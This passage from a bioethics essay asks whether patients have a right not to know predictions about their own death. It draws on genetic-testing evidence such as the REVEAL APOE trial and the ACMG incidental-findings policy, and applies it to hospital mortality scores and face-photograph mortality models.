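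The best randomised evidence comes from REVEAL, a series of American trials about the risk of Alzheimer's disease. They concern APOE, a gene whose ε4 version raises the risk without making the disease certain. In the main trial, published in 2009, 162 healthy adults with an affected parent received an estimate of their risk. The researchers randomly chose which of them would also learn their APOE result. Over the next year, anxiety and depression didn't differ reliably between the two groups. People who learned that they had ε4 were more distressed about the test than those who learned that they didn't, but on average they were no more anxious or depressed than people who weren't told.

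These results support the critics who say the harm is usually mild, but only for people who want to know. About a quarter of the people the researchers approached through registries joined the trial, compared with nearly two-thirds of those who had volunteered themselves. The researchers also excluded people with severe anxiety or depression. REVEAL therefore has the same gap as the American study of cancer patients, in which hardly anyone heard an estimate they hadn't wanted.

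In the year after learning their results, about 17% of participants with ε4 changed their long-term care insurance, compared with about 2% of those without ε4. Learning an APOE result can't prevent Alzheimer's, so this is good evidence that people can use a prediction even when they can't change the outcome. The difference also suggests why insurers might want the same information.

A laboratory that sequences a patient's genes to explain one illness can also look for signs of other illnesses, which are called incidental findings. In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics recommended that laboratories check 56 genes whenever they did such sequencing, and report harmful variants to the patient's doctor whatever the patient preferred. A patient who didn't want to know could avoid this only by refusing the sequencing. After strong criticism, the college changed its position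 in 2014 so that patients could opt out of the extra analysis.

In *Is There a Right Not to Know Genetic Information about Oneself?*, Berkman says the underlying question is whether to honour a refusal if the patient would lose a chance to benefit from the information. The 2013 policy overrode patients' preferences, but its 56 genes were mostly linked to cancers and heart conditions that doctors can often prevent or treat, and the Huntington's gene wasn't among them. So even that policy depended on a benefit that a prediction of death within a year usually can't offer.

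Patients also opted out before the analysis, so their choice revealed nothing about their genes, and nobody had to decide whether to withhold a result from them.

### Where the comparison with genetics fails

The genetic debate mostly assumes that somebody orders a test. A mortality score can appear without anyone having asked for it.

| | Huntington's test | Mortality score |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The person at risk | The hospital, often for every patient |
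| What it needs | A blood sample | Information already in the record |
| How long the result holds | For life | Until the next calculation, often a day later |
| If she doesn't want to know | No result exists | The result exists and staff may see it |
| Time to change her mind | Usually years | Perhaps weeks |
| What it says about relatives | Their risk of the same disease | Nothing about their health |

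Someone who avoids the Huntington's test also stops doctors from treating her as a person who will get the disease. A patient who tells her doctor that she doesn't want to hear a mortality score doesn't have this protection, because the doctor and others making decisions about her care may already have seen it.

A genetic test result stays true, but a mortality score that is updated daily may fall by Thursday because Monday's infection has cleared. If a doctor tells a patient Monday's score, someone should also tell her Thursday's, and a hospital that plans to disclose scores should decide in advance who will do this. If a patient declines to know her score, her refusal has to cover later scores as well as today's, unless she changes her mind.

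Some newer genetic predictions are closer to mortality scores. *Predicting* (Ada Lovelace Institute and Nuffield Council on Bioethics, 2024) examines polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate a person's risk of a disease. Once an organisation has a person's genome, it can calculate new scores from it, and that person will struggle to limit what it infers now or later. The report proposes a more detailed form of consent that would let people rule out particular uses of their data. A hospital could apply this idea to its records, so that a patient could allow software to check for dangerous drug combinations but not to estimate when she will die.

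### A patient who wants no forecasts

Suppose a 70-year-old woman with advanced lung cancer comes into hospital with pneumonia, and the model flags her. When her doctor asks how much she wants to know about the future, she says she wants no forecasts. Nobody has recorded what she would want if she got worse, and her oncologist will soon have to decide whether to offer more chemotherapy.

"No forecasts" could mean that she doesn't want to hear a number of months, that she doesn't want to hear anything about getting worse, or that she objects to the software making a prediction. The doctor should first ask her which she means. The four policies below suit different answers.

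Acting on the flag without telling the patient would spare her the news while still reminding the doctor. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the doctor does with the flag. If the doctor checks her pain more often or offers a visit from the palliative care team, she can see what is being offered and turn it down. But if the flag makes the oncologist less inclined to offer chemotherapy, she may never learn that she had a choice. This worry is realistic because chemotherapy near the end of life fell at Penn and in Tennessee by more than the extra conversations and visits seemed able to explain.

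So silent use can affect her care without her knowledge. A reasonable limit would be to let the flag influence whom the doctor visits but not which treatments the doctor offers. If the oncologist thinks chemotherapy won't help, there should be a medical reason, such as weakness or failing kidneys, and the oncologist can explain it without saying how long the patient may live. A score alone isn't enough, since it doesn't predict whether a particular drug would work.

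A patient who isn't told her score also can't correct a mistake in it. Fessenko describes a model that rated people with asthma as being at low risk of dying from pneumonia. Hospitals had usually admitted such patients immediately, so few of them had died, and the rating reflected the low number of deaths without accounting for the prompt admission. A patient who knew about such a score could at least point out that she had asthma.

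The doctor could give the patient more control over her care by offering to discuss her wishes without disclosing a prognosis. For example, the doctor could ask whether she would want a ventilator if the pneumonia got worse. Her answers would then guide her treatment, which the model's flag alone should not do.

However, her answers may depend on a false idea of how long she has to live, and she may guess why the doctor is asking. Davies makes a similar point about medical advice, which can reveal the condition that a patient didn't want to hear about. The doctor can reduce this risk by talking about the pneumonia, which the patient already knows is serious, and by stopping if she wants to.

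Asking patients about their preferences before any scoring is the closest match to the 2014 change in genetics. The question would reveal nothing about a patient's prognosis, and staff would know what she wanted before they saw a flag. For this woman it comes too late for the first score, but her answer can still govern what staff tell her about later ones. Asking mostly takes staff time, though there is also a risk that an answer a patient gave when she felt well no longer fits. The Huntington's surveys suggest that this risk is real, and that a patient who once said yes should get another chance to say no before she hears anything.

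Excluding the patient from scoring is the only policy that fully respects an objection to the prediction itself. Fessenko argues that patients should be able to reject predictive software and still receive care based on other methods. That condition is essential here because exclusion would also remove the reminder that leads staff to ask about her wishes. A clinic could replace the reminder by offering that conversation to everyone with advanced lung cancer. But excluding her now wouldn't make staff forget the flag they have already seen, and her doctor would still form an opinion about how long she has to live.

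| Policy | What it protects | What it costs | Could it steer her care without her knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the flag silently | Her wish not to hear | Her chance to question the score | Yes, unless staff limit its use to offers she can refuse |
| Offer a talk with no prognosis | Her say over treatment | Answers may rest on false expectations, and she may guess | Less easily, because her own wishes are on record |
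| Ask before any scoring | Her choice about information | Staff time, and answers that go out of date | Still possible if staff can see the score |
| Exclude her from scoring | Her objection to the prediction | The reminder, unless staff replace it | Not through the score |

If a patient objects only to hearing a prediction, the doctor should offer to talk about her wishes without giving a prognosis, and record her preference beside the model's flag. Excluding her from scoring would take away something useful without giving her anything she asked for. If she objects to the software itself, the hospital should stop scoring her and have a person remember to ask about her wishes.

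### Predictions from a photograph

The arguments above all concern software that uses a patient's record, but in late 2026 researchers at the University of Copenhagen published a model that predicts death from a photograph of a patient's face. Pearson (2026) reports in *Face-gazing AI outperforms standard means of predicting mortality* that they trained it on pictures of more than 27,000 patients from Danish emergency departments. It predicted deaths within three days and within 30 days better than standard risk scores.

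Staff had taken the facial photographs to avoid mixing patients up, according to 凤凰网's news report *丹麦最新研究：只靠一张面部照片，AI就有望帮患者预测死亡风险* (2026). A patient who agreed to a picture for that purpose had not agreed to a prediction of her death, and had little reason to expect one. The same is true of blood tests later used in a mortality score, but a face is harder to withhold than a blood sample, which a patient can refuse without anyone thinking it strange.

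The model's most useful result was a group of patients whom staff had rated as low-risk but who had a more than 13-fold increase in their risk of death. A large multiple of a small risk can still be small. For example, if 2 in 1,000 low-risk patients would normally die within the month, 13 times that would be 26 in 1,000, and more than 97% of the flagged group would survive the month. A doctor who told these patients that software had flagged them as likely to die would badly mislead them.

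The purpose of the flag also differs. The researchers suggest that it could prompt closer monitoring or further tests, and some of the deaths it predicts may be preventable. This makes the flag more like a finding in one of the 56 genes than a prediction of death from advanced cancer. A patient who wants no forecasts very probably still wants a nurse to check on her if she is about to deteriorate. Silent use is easier to defend here, because it leads to more care and she can refuse any test that follows. It would be harder to defend if a hospital used the same score to decide who should get a scarce intensive care bed. Pearson notes that the researchers mention allocating limited resources as a possible use.

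The Danish model isn't ready for use in hospitals, and its developers want to test it further and combine it with vital signs and laboratory results. They also tested it on Wikipedia photographs of celebrities who had died, which suggests that such predictions could easily be used outside medicine.

Other researchers have already linked photographs of faces to mortality. *Face photo-based age acceleration predicts all-cause mortality and differs among occupations* describes models trained and tested on 442,110 photographs of famous people. In the United States, a tool called FaceAge estimates the age of a person's body from a photograph of their face. According to Harvard Gazette's *Predicting cancer outcomes with a selfie* (2026), two newer studies of the tool link better survival to looking younger than one's age and to appearing to age more slowly during cancer treatment. The developers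 hope it could one day screen anyone who uploads a photograph.

The Star's *AI tool uses selfies to predict biological age and cancer survival* (2025) reported that the researchers planned a public website where people could submit their pictures for research. It warned that the results might cause anxiety, though they might also encourage healthy changes. The project's page, AIM's *FaceAge*, now invites adults to help test the tool.

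A person who uploads her own photograph has chosen the test, so in that respect she is more like someone taking a Huntington's test than a patient flagged by a hospital model. But she may get the result alone on her phone, with no counsellor to ask whether she is ready for it. A website could copy part of what genetic clinics do by explaining what the result might show, making her wait a day, and asking again whether she wants to see it.

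Someone whose picture is uploaded by another person is much harder to protect. The right that Davies and Savulescu describe is a claim on professionals such as doctors, so a cousin who runs a holiday photograph through an app and announces the result doesn't violate it. The argument from privacy fits this case better because it can apply no matter who makes the prediction. In practice, protection would have to come from rules for the companies that offer such tools, for example a ban on predicting a person's death without her consent. Such a ban would be difficult to enforce because a company can't easily tell whose face is in a photograph.

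Some people would never learn of the forecasts made about them. If an insurer estimated a customer's survival from her profile picture and raised her premium, the forecast would harm her even though she never learned of it, as she may have wished. She needs a limit on who may make or use the prediction, which a right not to know doesn't provide. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Nuffield Council recommend a legal ban on British insurers using genomic data. The same reasons apply to a face, which reveals less about a person's future than a genome might but is far easier to obtain.
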